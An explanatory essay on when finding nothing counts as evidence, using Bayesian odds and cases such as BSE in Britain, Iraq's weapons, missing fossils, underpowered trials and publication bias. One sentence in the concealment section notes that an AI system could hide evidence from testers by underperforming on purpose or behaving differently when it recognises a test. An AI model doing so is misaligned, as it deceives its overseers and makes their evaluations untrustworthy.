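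There is better evidence than silence on that larger question. In 1941 the historian Yang Zhijiu published a Chinese order from 1290 about supplies for three envoys to Persia. Their names match those of the envoys Polo said he travelled with on his way home. The order does not mention Polo, but he is unlikely to have known the names unless he travelled with them or spoke to someone who had.

### BSE in Britain

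Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets identified in 1986. It belongs to the same group of diseases as scrapie, which affects sheep, and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), which affects people. Cummings recounts that the authorities encouraged the public to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans.

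As a precaution, the government banned certain cattle offal, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food in November 1989, because these parts were the most likely to carry the infection. But ministers sometimes claimed much more than "no evidence". Hansard (1996), the official record of debates in Parliament, includes a February 1994 answer by John Redwood, then Secretary of State for Wales: "Beef can be safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children". He added that this included patients in hospital.

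Redwood may have meant that the offal ban made beef safe even if BSE could infect people. In that case he was relying on slaughterhouses to remove all the offal, but in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses. If he instead meant that BSE was harmless to people, he was relying on the lack of human cases.

### Why human cases could not yet have appeared

Diseases in this group take years to cause symptoms. Scientists knew this when BSE appeared, so Cummings holds that the lack of human cases in the early months did not justify any conclusion. If BSE took ten years to make people ill, someone infected by eating beef in 1985 would still have seemed healthy in 1990, so doctors that year would have seen no cases whether or not BSE could infect people.

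It is harder to say how long a wait would have been enough. Cummings asks whether ten, twenty or thirty years without a case would do, and leaves the question open. French patients who caught CJD from growth hormone taken from human corpses provide a rough guide. *Prospective 25-year surveillance of prion diseases in France, 1992 to 2016* reports that nearly all of them had incubation periods of 25 years or less. One apparently had an incubation period of 31 years, but may have had an unrelated form of CJD. Nobody in 1990 had comparable figures for people infected by cattle, so nobody could have said when the lack of cases would become reassuring.

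In 1990 the government set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for unusual cases of CJD, which made it much more likely that someone would notice if BSE infected people. Evidence could also come from animals. In the same year vets found a similar brain disease in a domestic cat, the first recorded in cats. This was a warning that BSE might spread beyond cattle, though it did not show that people could catch it.

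### Why evidence about scrapie was not enough

Much of the official confidence came from evidence about scrapie, a disease of sheep. In 1987 Paul Brown and four colleagues published a study in *Neurology* on whether scrapie had ever passed to people. They used a fifteen-year investigation in France and a review of the world literature on CJD, and found no evidence that it had. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, judges that their argument met both of her conditions, because the French investigation allowed them to treat the records as complete and the literature review allowed them to say that they had searched those records exhaustively.

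Fifteen years is not long for such slow diseases, but farmers had known scrapie for more than two hundred years and people had eaten sheep from affected flocks throughout, so human cases had plenty of time to appear. New evidence could still overturn the conclusion. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, a review of a related disease in deer, cites a single study in which researchers transmitted scrapie from a sheep to primates. That is some reason for doubt, although a laboratory infection is different from one caught by eating mutton.

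Scientists then used the conclusion about scrapie in their assessments of BSE, most of which, according to Cummings, rested on an analogy between the two diseases. They reasoned that because BSE resembled scrapie, which did not infect people, BSE probably would not infect them either. The analogy also seemed to solve the problem of time, because if BSE was simply scrapie in cattle, people had been eating the infection for two centuries without harm.

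But Brown's team had searched for evidence about scrapie, so even complete records could not have contained a human case of BSE. Applying their findings to BSE required separate evidence that the two diseases behaved alike, and there were reasons to doubt that they did. If BSE came from scrapie, as many scientists then thought, it had already crossed into a new species and might have changed in a way that let it infect others. If it came from somewhere else, scrapie was an even poorer guide. The infected cat weakened the analogy in either case, because nobody had known scrapie to spread to cats.

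BSE was new, so the lack of human cases was only weak evidence that it was safe for people. That evidence would gradually have become stronger if more years had passed without a case. More research on whether scrapie affects people would not have justified comparing the two diseases, because the doubt was about whether BSE behaved like scrapie.

### The announcement of March 1996 and the inquiry

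On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, told Parliament that the Edinburgh unit had found a previously unrecognised pattern of disease in ten people under 42 with CJD. Medical histories, genetic analysis and a search for other causes had not adequately explained the cases. The government's scientific advisers concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989.

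In the same statement, Dorrell said there was still no scientific proof that people could catch BSE from beef. Five days later, he reported that the advisers could not confirm a causal link but still thought BSE the most likely explanation (Hansard, 25 March 1996). "No proof" was therefore as accurate in March 1996 as in 1990, even though the advisers' view of the danger had changed completely.

When an MP asked whether earlier advice had ruled out any danger, Dorrell said it had not. He said the advice had always been that there was "no proof, no evidence, of a link", and that the government had introduced its controls in case there was one. That may be a fair account of the advice, but Redwood had not mentioned the possibility of a link in his answer two years earlier.

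Dorrell also made a new claim of the same kind. He told the House that there was at present no evidence that age affected the risk. His advisers had had the new findings for only a few weeks and had not yet given specific advice about children. But he treated the question as open and asked them to consider that weekend whether children were at greater risk.

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE, because ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote. But they had been so concerned to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that they campaigned to reassure the public, which the inquiry judged a mistake. The inquiry also concluded that BSE had probably come from a new source in the 1970s, perhaps a genetic mutation, rather than from ordinary scrapie. The human disease, now called variant CJD,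 has killed 178 people in Britain.

The inquiry paid particular attention to the Southwood Working Party, the first expert group to advise on BSE. In 1989 the group called the risk to people remote but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. Officials and ministers later repeatedly cited this provisional opinion as if it were an established scientific finding.

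## How to calculate what an empty search shows

Probability theory can quantify the strength of evidence such as a year without a human case of BSE. The calculation requires estimates of how likely the claim was before the search and how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim was true.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Suppose a fishing boat has disappeared, and the coastguard thinks there is a 50% chance that it sank in a certain bay. A ship searches the bay with sonar and finds nothing. The crew know from experience that they find nine out of ten wrecks of this size, and that they never mistake anything else for a wreck. How likely is it now that the boat is in the bay?

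The tool for this is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The theorem is then:

odds after the search = odds before the search × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The crew have a 10% chance of finding nothing if the boat is in the bay and a 100% chance if it is somewhere else, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds that the boat is in the bay from 1:1 to 1:10, and the probability that it is there becomes 1 in 11, or about 9%.

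If the bay were so deep that the crew found only one wreck in ten, the same log entry, "nothing found", would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and would lower the probability only from 50% to 47%.

### Why finding nothing counts against the claim

Let H be the hypothesis that the boat is in the bay, and let E be the event that the crew find the boat. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E | not-H) is its probability if H is false. E supports H when P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not-H).

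The crew either find the boat or don't, so:

- P(no E | H) = 1 − P(E | H)
- P(no E | not-H) = 1 − P(E | not-H)

If P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not-H), then P(no E | H), which equals 1 − P(E | H), must be smaller than P(no E | not-H). The likelihood ratio for H is then below 1, so finding nothing lowers the odds on H. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", because an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

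Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this proof to argue that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. He assumes that the person searching is not already sure that H is true (uncertainty), that E is more probable if H is true than if it is false (which he calls genuine evidence), and that the person takes into account everything they know (total evidence).

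Stephens explains total evidence with the example of a cabin in the snow. Bears leave tracks, so a lack of tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But suppose he is staying with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. He would then see no tracks whether or not a bear had come, so their absence would not be evidence either way. A calculation that left out the friend would give the wrong answer.

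The assumption of genuine evidence also rules out cases where nobody searched. If Stephens never looks outside, his chance of seeing tracks is about zero with or without a bear, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Similarly, a company that has never looked for a drug's side effects has no evidence that there are none. Stephens thinks this is one sense in which the slogan is arguably true.

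The proof shows only the direction of the change. By this reasoning, astronomers who have listened for radio signals from other civilisations and heard none have some evidence that no such civilisations exist. But if they have listened to only a tiny fraction of the stars, on a few frequencies, the evidence may be too slight to matter.

### Detection probability sets the strength

The detection probability is the chance that a search would find evidence of a thing if the thing were there. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio for an empty search is 1 minus the detection probability. The table shows how likely the thing still is after an empty search.

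| Probability before the search | Detection probability 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The bottom row covers cases like the neighbour who went indoors a minute before the visitor rang. If the visitor is 90% sure that she is at home, and she answers the bell nine times in ten when she is at home, the chance that she is there falls to 47% if nobody answers. If the visitor had been only 50% sure, it would fall to 9%.

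When false alarms are possible, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f), where d is the detection probability and f is the chance of a false alarm. Occasional false alarms make little difference. If the sonar crew reported a wreck in 5% of empty bays, a search that found nothing would leave a 9.5% chance that the boat was there, instead of 9.1%.

A negative result can be very informative even when frequent false alarms make a positive one weak evidence. A kitchen smoke alarm might go off in 99% of fires and also, because of the toaster, on 60% of ordinary mornings. Its ringing then raises the odds of a fire by a factor of only 1.65, but its silence lowers them by a factor of 40.

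Several weak searches can add up to a strong one. Searches are independent if missing the boat once makes it no more likely that the next search will miss it too, which isn't true of two searches with the same broken sonar. If the searches are independent, we multiply their chances of missing the boat to get the chance that they all miss it. Ten searches with a detection probability of 10% each would all miss a boat that was there with probability 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35%. If the probability that the boat was there started at 50%, ten empty searches would reduce it to 26%. The coastguard would need 22 such searches to do as well as one with a detection probability of 90%.

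### Missing fossils

Elliott Sober used this kind of calculation in 2009 to ask what a missing fossil shows about evolution. Biologists want to know whether two species have a common ancestor or arose separately. If they evolved from a common ancestor by small steps, intermediate forms must once have existed. If they arose separately, an intermediate form might still have existed, with probability *q*. If an intermediate form did exist, biologists will observe a fossil of it with probability *a*.

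The chance of observing the fossil is therefore *a* under common ancestry and *qa* under separate ancestry. Finding it favours common ancestry by a factor of *a*/*qa*, or 1/*q*, while not finding it favours separate ancestry by a factor of (1 − *qa*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.01, since very few animals become fossils that anyone digs up. Finding the fossil then favours common ancestry by a factor of 2, while not finding it favours separate ancestry by a factor of about 1.005. For someone who initially thought common ancestry was 50% likely, a find would raise that probability to 67%, and finding nothing would lower it to 49.9%. So a creationist who points to a gap in the fossil record is citing real but very weak evidence.

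This depends on *a* being small. If biologists were 99% likely to observe any intermediate that had existed, not finding one would favour separate ancestry by a factor of about 50, though finding one would favour common ancestry by a factor of only 2. A hundred independent digs, each with a 1% chance of finding an intermediate that had existed, would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If all of them failed, the result would favour separate ancestry by a factor of about 1.9.

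Sober concludes that we should read the slogan charitably. Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but often very weak evidence.

Strevens doubts that statisticians who print the slogan on T-shirts mean this, since they know it is false. He suggests that they mean *objective* evidence, which requires scientists to agree on the probabilities involved. To work out the chance of missing a fossil, a palaeontologist has to make assumptions about where the animal lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been preserved and whether an expedition would dig in the right place, and other palaeontologists will make different ones.

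Strevens argues that finding the fossil can still be objective evidence, even though the chance of a find depends on all the same things, because *a* cancels out when biologists find it. Someone who thinks *a* is 1% and someone who thinks it is 90% will agree that a find favours common ancestry by a factor of 2, as long as they agree about *q*. If there is no find, the first person calculates a factor of 1.005 against common ancestry and the second a factor of 5.5. They agree about the direction of the evidence, but they can't agree whether to give up on the intermediate form or keep digging.

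Strevens interprets the slogan rather than defending it, and he admits that the view may go too far. On this view, no amount of fruitless searching counts as scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless the searchers have looked everywhere it could be.

That seems too strong, because people can often measure a detection probability. An airport can find out how often its guards notice a knife by sending testers through with knives in their bags. Palaeontologists can count how many living species have known fossils. That figure may not apply exactly to an extinct animal, but it narrows the disagreement. When nobody can measure the detection probability, giving the answer for both a low and a high estimate is still more useful than ignoring the search.

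### Statistical power

Medical researchers call a trial's detection probability its statistical power. This is the chance that the trial will give a statistically significant result if the treatment has an effect of a stated size. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good.

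Doctors often call a trial without a significant result "negative", as if it had shown that the treatment makes no difference. Altman and Bland (1995) object in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that such a trial has usually only failed to find evidence of a difference. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

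One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein for patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100, so the trial's power to detect a worthwhile difference was only 5%. They still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

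That trial had a 95% chance of a non-significant result if there was a worthwhile difference, and about the same chance if there was none, because the convention is to accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so the result gave doctors no reason to change their minds. In a trial with 90% power, a non-significant result would be evidence against a difference of that size, because it would be more than nine times as likely if there were no difference.

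Small trials can be useful when combined. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack. Only five gave a significant result. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had looked negative individually, which long delayed recognition of the drugs' value.

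Some null results are stronger than this. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated how much each of 43 null results from the same journal's 2015 volume favoured "no effect" over "some effect". The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely, and larger trials generally gave stronger evidence. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" can't tell a strong null result from a weak one, so Altman and Bland advise looking for the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

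They also listed some familiar claims that there was no evidence of harm, including one about whether BSE could spread from cows, and asked whether anyone should be comfortable with them. They published the list in August 1995, seven months before Stephen Dorrell told Parliament about the ten unusual cases of CJD.

### The rule of three

A surgeon who has done 100 operations of a certain kind without a death may want to know how high the risk of death could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons who report no complications. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For this surgeon, the limit is about 3%.

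The rule comes from asking how high the risk would have to be to make such a clean record surprising. If each operation has a risk *p*, the chance of *n* operations without a death is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, the chance is close to *e* to the power −*np*, which equals 0.05 when *np* is 2.996, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. For ten cases, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

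Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk.

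So 167 patients are far too few to show that the new agent is safer. Even if it were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the upper limit down to the old agent's risk.

The 95% means that if the risk were 1.8% or more, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would be at most 5%. This is easily misread as a 95% chance that the risk is below 1.8%. To say how probable the different risks are, we need to know how probable they were beforehand, as with the missing boat.

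Winkler and colleagues try one such starting point, in which the expected risk equals the old agent's and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is less than five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk is 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%. The estimate falls so far after so few patients because they chose a curve with most of its weight on risks very close to zero. A doctor who had been fairly sure that the new agent was about as risky as the old one would hardly change their estimate.

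They also warn against using the upper limit just to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The family wanted to know how likely she was to have the disorder. That depended on how often the test gave a false positive, and nobody had yet seen one.

If the test's false-positive rate were zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. With the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, the probability was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues used what experts knew about the test to estimate a rate of 1 in 14,000, which gave a probability of about 5%. Using the upper limit, the supposedly cautious figure, would have made them underestimate the danger to the baby.

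The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed the event, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If doctors noticed only half of the serious reactions to the contrast agent, the upper limit would double, to 3.6%.

A limit on how common something is may be of little use for deciding whether it exists at all. On the statistician Cook's blog, a reader imagined drawing 1,000 marbles from a box of a million, putting each one back, and finding no black ones. The rule of three would still allow for up to 3,000 black marbles in the box. The sample is almost worthless for deciding whether there is even one, because 1,000 draws would miss a single black marble 99.9% of the time. Cook replied that with animals, being very rare is itself evidence of being extinct, since a species needs a minimum population to survive. That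 is part of why the lack of dodo sightings is such good evidence that there are no dodos.

### Iraq's weapons

A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to find the stockpiles, searched for about fifteen months and found none. The Mail & Guardian's *Iraq had no WMD, inspectors conclude* (2004) puts the group at 1,200 inspectors, although Fox News' *U.S. Report Finds No WMD in Iraq* includes support staff in that number. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2004, Senator Carl Levin said that about 1,750 staff had visited 1,200 suspect sites (*The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005).

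How much the empty search should have changed someone's mind depends partly on how sure they were beforehand. Before the war, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had such weapons. If Cheney had meant this literally, no search could have changed his mind, because a probability of 100% stays at 100% no matter what a search fails to find. This is why Stephens has to assume that the person is uncertain before the search.

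Someone who was instead 90% sure, and who thought the search had a 90% chance of finding the stockpiles, should have ended up at 47%. To get down to 5%, they would have needed to think the search had a 99.4% chance of success.

That isn't absurd for large stockpiles. The group could go anywhere in occupied Iraq, and an army that has chemical weapons ready for use needs bunkers, guards and people who know where everything is. The probability of detecting a few forgotten shells was much lower. In the 1990s, Iraq had declared 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and by October 2004 inspectors had found 53 leftover rounds and did not know what had become of most of the rest. The search was therefore strong evidence against large stockpiles but only weak evidence that there were no old shells.

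According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*, Charles Duelfer, who led the group, put the chance of finding the stockpiles at less than 5%. He based this on the failed search and also on interviews with Saddam and other senior Iraqis, from which his team learned that Saddam had begun to end the banned programmes in 1991 in the hope of getting sanctions lifted. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer had expected to find more, and that he considered Iraq's decision to admit UN inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles.

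Hans Blix, who led those UN inspectors, said in 2004 that with a few more months before the war, they could have told the CIA that there were no weapons at the sites it had named. He was careful to limit his claim to those sites. If there was only a 50% chance that any weapons hidden in Iraq were at those sites, even a perfect search of them would have had a detection probability of 50% for Iraq as a whole.

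Stephens begins his paper with the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's use of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which he presents as a comment on UN inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq. But Rumsfeld said it on 6 June 2002, and UN inspectors were out of Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002. A report from the same trip, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld says West must act against terrorist threat without ‘absolute proof’*, mentions that Iraq was refusing inspections.

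According to the transcript of the press conference (NATO, 2002), a journalist asked Rumsfeld how the situation with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than people generally understood. He replied that he had gone back over old intelligence on important countries and compared the date of each event with the date analysts learned of it. Analysts had missed some significant events for two years and others for as long as thirteen. He then said that there were "unknown unknowns", and that the slogan was another way of saying this. Iraq came up only later, in answer to other questions.

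This makes his remark more reasonable than it is in Stephens's version. If intelligence agencies often take years to learn of a weapons programme, the probability of detecting a recent one is low, and hearing nothing about it is weak evidence that it does not exist. Rumsfeld had described a good way to estimate that probability, by checking how long analysts took to discover things that later turned out to be true.

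Rumsfeld was still wrong if he meant that an empty search is no evidence at all. An empty search with a low probability of detection leaves our estimate near where it started and can't raise it. Later in the same press conference he said that Iraq had a biological weapons programme "without question", and he would have needed other evidence for that.

### When the missing thing is an argument

The examples so far, such as wrecks, fossils and side effects, involve missing observations. Scientists sometimes reason in the same way when nobody has thought of something. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines the case where physicists have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none. An example is string theory, a proposed unified theory of physics that experiments cannot yet test.

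A theory doesn't predict that physicists will fail to think of a rival, so Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of possible alternatives. If there are few or none, physicists are more likely to come up empty-handed, and the theory they already have is more likely to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They prove that the failure raises the probability that the theory is adequate if five conditions hold:

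- Once we know how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about the theory.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Having more alternatives never makes the failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
- We are unsure how many alternatives there are, in a way that makes a difference both to the chance of failure and to the theory's chances.

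The proof works even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, unless they are certain of it.

Suppose physicists think their theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several. If it has none, it is 90% likely to be adequate, and if it has several, 30% likely. This makes the theory 60% likely to be adequate before they search for alternatives. Suppose they then search and find none. If they had an 80% chance of finding an alternative if any existed, the probability that the theory is adequate rises to 80%. If they had only a 10% chance, it rises to 62%.

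Dawid and colleagues see this as the main weakness of the argument in practice. The failure to find an alternative also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard, and may support that explanation more than the theory. They suggest looking at the record of similar theories. If physicists working in the same way have often produced theories that later passed their tests, there were probably few alternatives in those cases, and there may be few in this one. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists were confident that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and in 2012 experimenters at CERN found the particle it predicts. That is encouraging for this kind of reasoning, but string theorists have no comparable run of successes.

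In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) adapt the proof to missing reasons. They start from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's claim that the lack of a good argument for God's existence is itself a good argument against it. They replace the number of possible alternatives with the number of good arguments for God's existence. The more good arguments there are, the more likely it is that God exists and that someone looking for a good argument will find one. So someone who looks and finds none should become less confident that God exists.

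The obvious objection is that the same person may also have found no good argument *against* God's existence. Eva and Hartmann accept that this greatly restricts the method, and that anyone who counts only the missing arguments on one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They defend the method for cases where a person has no beliefs about possible arguments on the other side. Hanson thought existence claims are like this in general. In his view, nobody has an independent proof that there are no green goblins, and people who say there are none just mean that there is no good reason to believe in them.

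Hanson's view is hard to accept as a general rule, since people do offer arguments against God's existence, such as the amount of suffering in the world. But we don't need it, because we can include both searches in the calculation. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of finding a good argument for God's existence if God exists, and a 20% chance of finding a good argument against it if God does not. Suppose also, for simplicity, that bad arguments never fool them and that the two searches are independent. If they find neither, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.8, and a 50% probability that God exists falls to 38%. If the two chances had been equal, the missing arguments would have cancelled out, as they do in the medieval proof of God's existence and its twin.

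## How to check whether the missing evidence has another explanation

An empty search counts against a claim only if finding nothing is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. We can check this by assuming the claim is true and estimating how often the search would still find nothing.

Sherlock Holmes reasons this way in "Silver Blaze", an example that Stephens takes from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. Someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and the stable dog does not bark. Dogs usually bark at strangers and rarely at people they know, so the silence is evidence that the visitor was not a stranger. Someone has also drugged the stable boy. If Holmes had learned that the dog had eaten the same drug, he could have concluded nothing from its silence, because a drugged dog is quiet whoever comes in.

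### Concealment

Stephens's example of a friend who covers up bear tracks raises the same problem. Once we learn about the friend, we can no longer expect a bear's visit to leave tracks for us to see. This information is an undercutting defeater, though Stephens does not use that term.

People who hide evidence rarely hide all of it, so finding none can still make an event less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bear came, and bears leave visible tracks on 90% of their visits. If nobody covers the tracks, finding none lowers the probability of a visit to 9%. If the friend covers every track, the probability stays at 50%. If the friend fails to cover the tracks after half of the visits, the chance of seeing no tracks after a visit is 55%, and the probability of a visit falls to 35%.

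Anyone who dislikes a negative result can suggest that somebody hid the evidence, so we should also ask how likely that is. If there is a 5% chance that the friend would cover up any tracks, the probability that the friend visited, given that we found none, is 13% instead of 9%. The possibility of a cover-up is then a poor reason to ignore the clean snow. Broom marks by the door would make it a better reason, because they would make a cover-up more likely.

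An AI system could similarly hide evidence from its testers by underperforming on purpose, or by recognising a test and behaving differently during it.

### Fishing nets and firing squads

Evidence can also be missing because of how we look for it. Sober's 2009 paper on missing fossils discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes are big enough for fish of ten inches or less to swim through. Every fish in the catch is longer than that, and the person concludes that the lake has no smaller fish. The catch would contain no small fish whether the lake had thousands of them or none, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

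This is an observation selection effect, in which our method limits what we could have observed. Here, we can correct it by using a net with smaller holes.

Sober also discusses a harder case, in which all twelve marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner, who survives. If each marksman hits the target nine times in ten, the chance that all twelve missed by accident is one in a trillion. The prisoner naturally concludes that they meant to miss.

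One objection is that the prisoner could not have observed the squad hitting, because a dead prisoner observes nothing. Every prisoner who considers the question will therefore find that the squad missed, just as every catch from Eddington's net contains only large fish. On this view, surviving is no evidence of what the marksmen intended.

The prisoner can conclude that the squad meant to miss, because a journalist watching from the wall could conclude this and the prisoner knows everything the journalist knows. The squad would almost never leave a living prisoner unless it meant to, so the prisoner's survival is evidence of its intent. The net's catch, by contrast, doesn't show which kind of lake it came from, because the net would produce the same catch from either.

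### Can survivors infer that they were safe?

A similar dispute concerns disasters that could have wiped out humanity. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often these events have happened in the past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers, because nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past.

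Imagine a hundred planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that life has a 10% chance of surviving. About fifty planets escape the catastrophe, and life survives on five of the other fifty. Of the 55 planets that still have observers, only five, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their records. Most observers would therefore think their planet had been much safer than it was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the analogy between the anthropic shadow and survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* illustrates a similar objection with an example. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times and will probably paint a blue tile red if the coin ever lands heads. Experiments that end with a blue tile will have fewer heads than average. But anyone who can see the list of flips can estimate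 the coin's bias by counting the heads, and the colour of the tile adds no further information. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point about observers on a planet with a blue sky.

In the case of catastrophes, the list of flips corresponds to the historical record, and the tile corresponds to our survival. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe was either 50% or 10%, we think the two are equally likely, and the record shows no catastrophe. A clean record had a 50% chance if the risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low, so the probability that the risk was high falls from 50% to 36%. Without a catastrophe, we would have survived whether the risk was high or low, so our survival doesn't change this figure.

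Someone who takes our existence for granted would compare only the planets that still have observers. About 91% of these have a clean record if the risk is high, and 99% if it is low. The probability that the risk is high then falls only from 50% to 48%.

Both calculations are correct, but they start from different opinions. The 50% in the first does not yet take our survival into account, while the 50% in the second already does, so without our survival we would have put the probability that the risk is high at 62%. The critics are therefore right that once we have counted the catastrophes in the record, our survival is no reason to raise the estimate. It is harder to say what our starting opinion should be, because nobody has ever held an opinion before existing, whereas the prisoner was alive to hold one before the shots.

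Even if the critics are right, a clean record may be too short to be reassuring. By the rule of three, eighty years without a nuclear war would still be compatible with a risk of nearly 4% a year.

### Trials that nobody published

If medical journals never published failed trials, a doctor searching them would find no failed trials of a drug whether or not it worked.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues showed how close this was to the truth for antidepressants. They checked whether journals had published 74 trials, covering twelve drugs, that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were written up in a way that made the results look positive, and only three appeared as failures. A doctor who read every published report would have thought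 that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

The doctor could not have corrected this by reading the journals more carefully. A list of trials compiled before their results were known helps. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient, so a reviewer can now look for registered trials that have no published results.

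### Searches that share a fault

Repeating a search makes the evidence much stronger only if the searches don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the missing boat that the coastguard is looking for has a fibreglass hull. Before searching, the crew think there is a 50% chance that the boat is in the bay and a 20% chance that their sonar cannot detect fibreglass at all. If the boat is there and the sonar can detect fibreglass, each search has a 90% chance of finding it.

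A search can miss a boat that is there in two ways. There is a 20% chance that the sonar is blind to it, in which case the search is certain to miss. There is an 80% chance that the sonar works, in which case the search misses one time in ten. The total is:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28

The odds that the boat is there fall from 1:1 to 0.28:1, which is a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%.

The chance that all *n* searches miss the boat is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ. The second term quickly approaches zero as *n* grows, but the 0.2 remains, because a sonar that cannot detect fibreglass will miss the boat every time.

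| Empty searches | Chance that all miss a boat that is there | Probability that the boat is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 21.9% |
| 2 | 0.208 | 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.2008 | 16.7% |
| No limit | approaches 0.2 | approaches 16.7% |

The probability can't go below 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%, however often the crew repeat the search. If they overlooked the shared fault and treated two searches as independent, each with a 28% chance of missing, they would calculate 7%.

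Trying a different method is more useful than repeating the same one. The crew could tow a magnetometer, which responds to the iron in the boat's engine. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finding the boat, and its failures are independent of the sonar's. After one empty sonar search and one empty magnetometer search, the probability is 0.14 / 1.14, or 12%, which is lower than any number of sonar searches could make it. Any independent method with more than a 29% chance of finding the boat would lower the probability further than repeating the sonar search endlessly.

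The crew could also test the sonar by sinking a similar hull in a known place. If they find it, the sonar can detect fibreglass, and the original empty search leaves a 9% probability that the missing boat is in the searched area. A second empty search would lower that to 1%.

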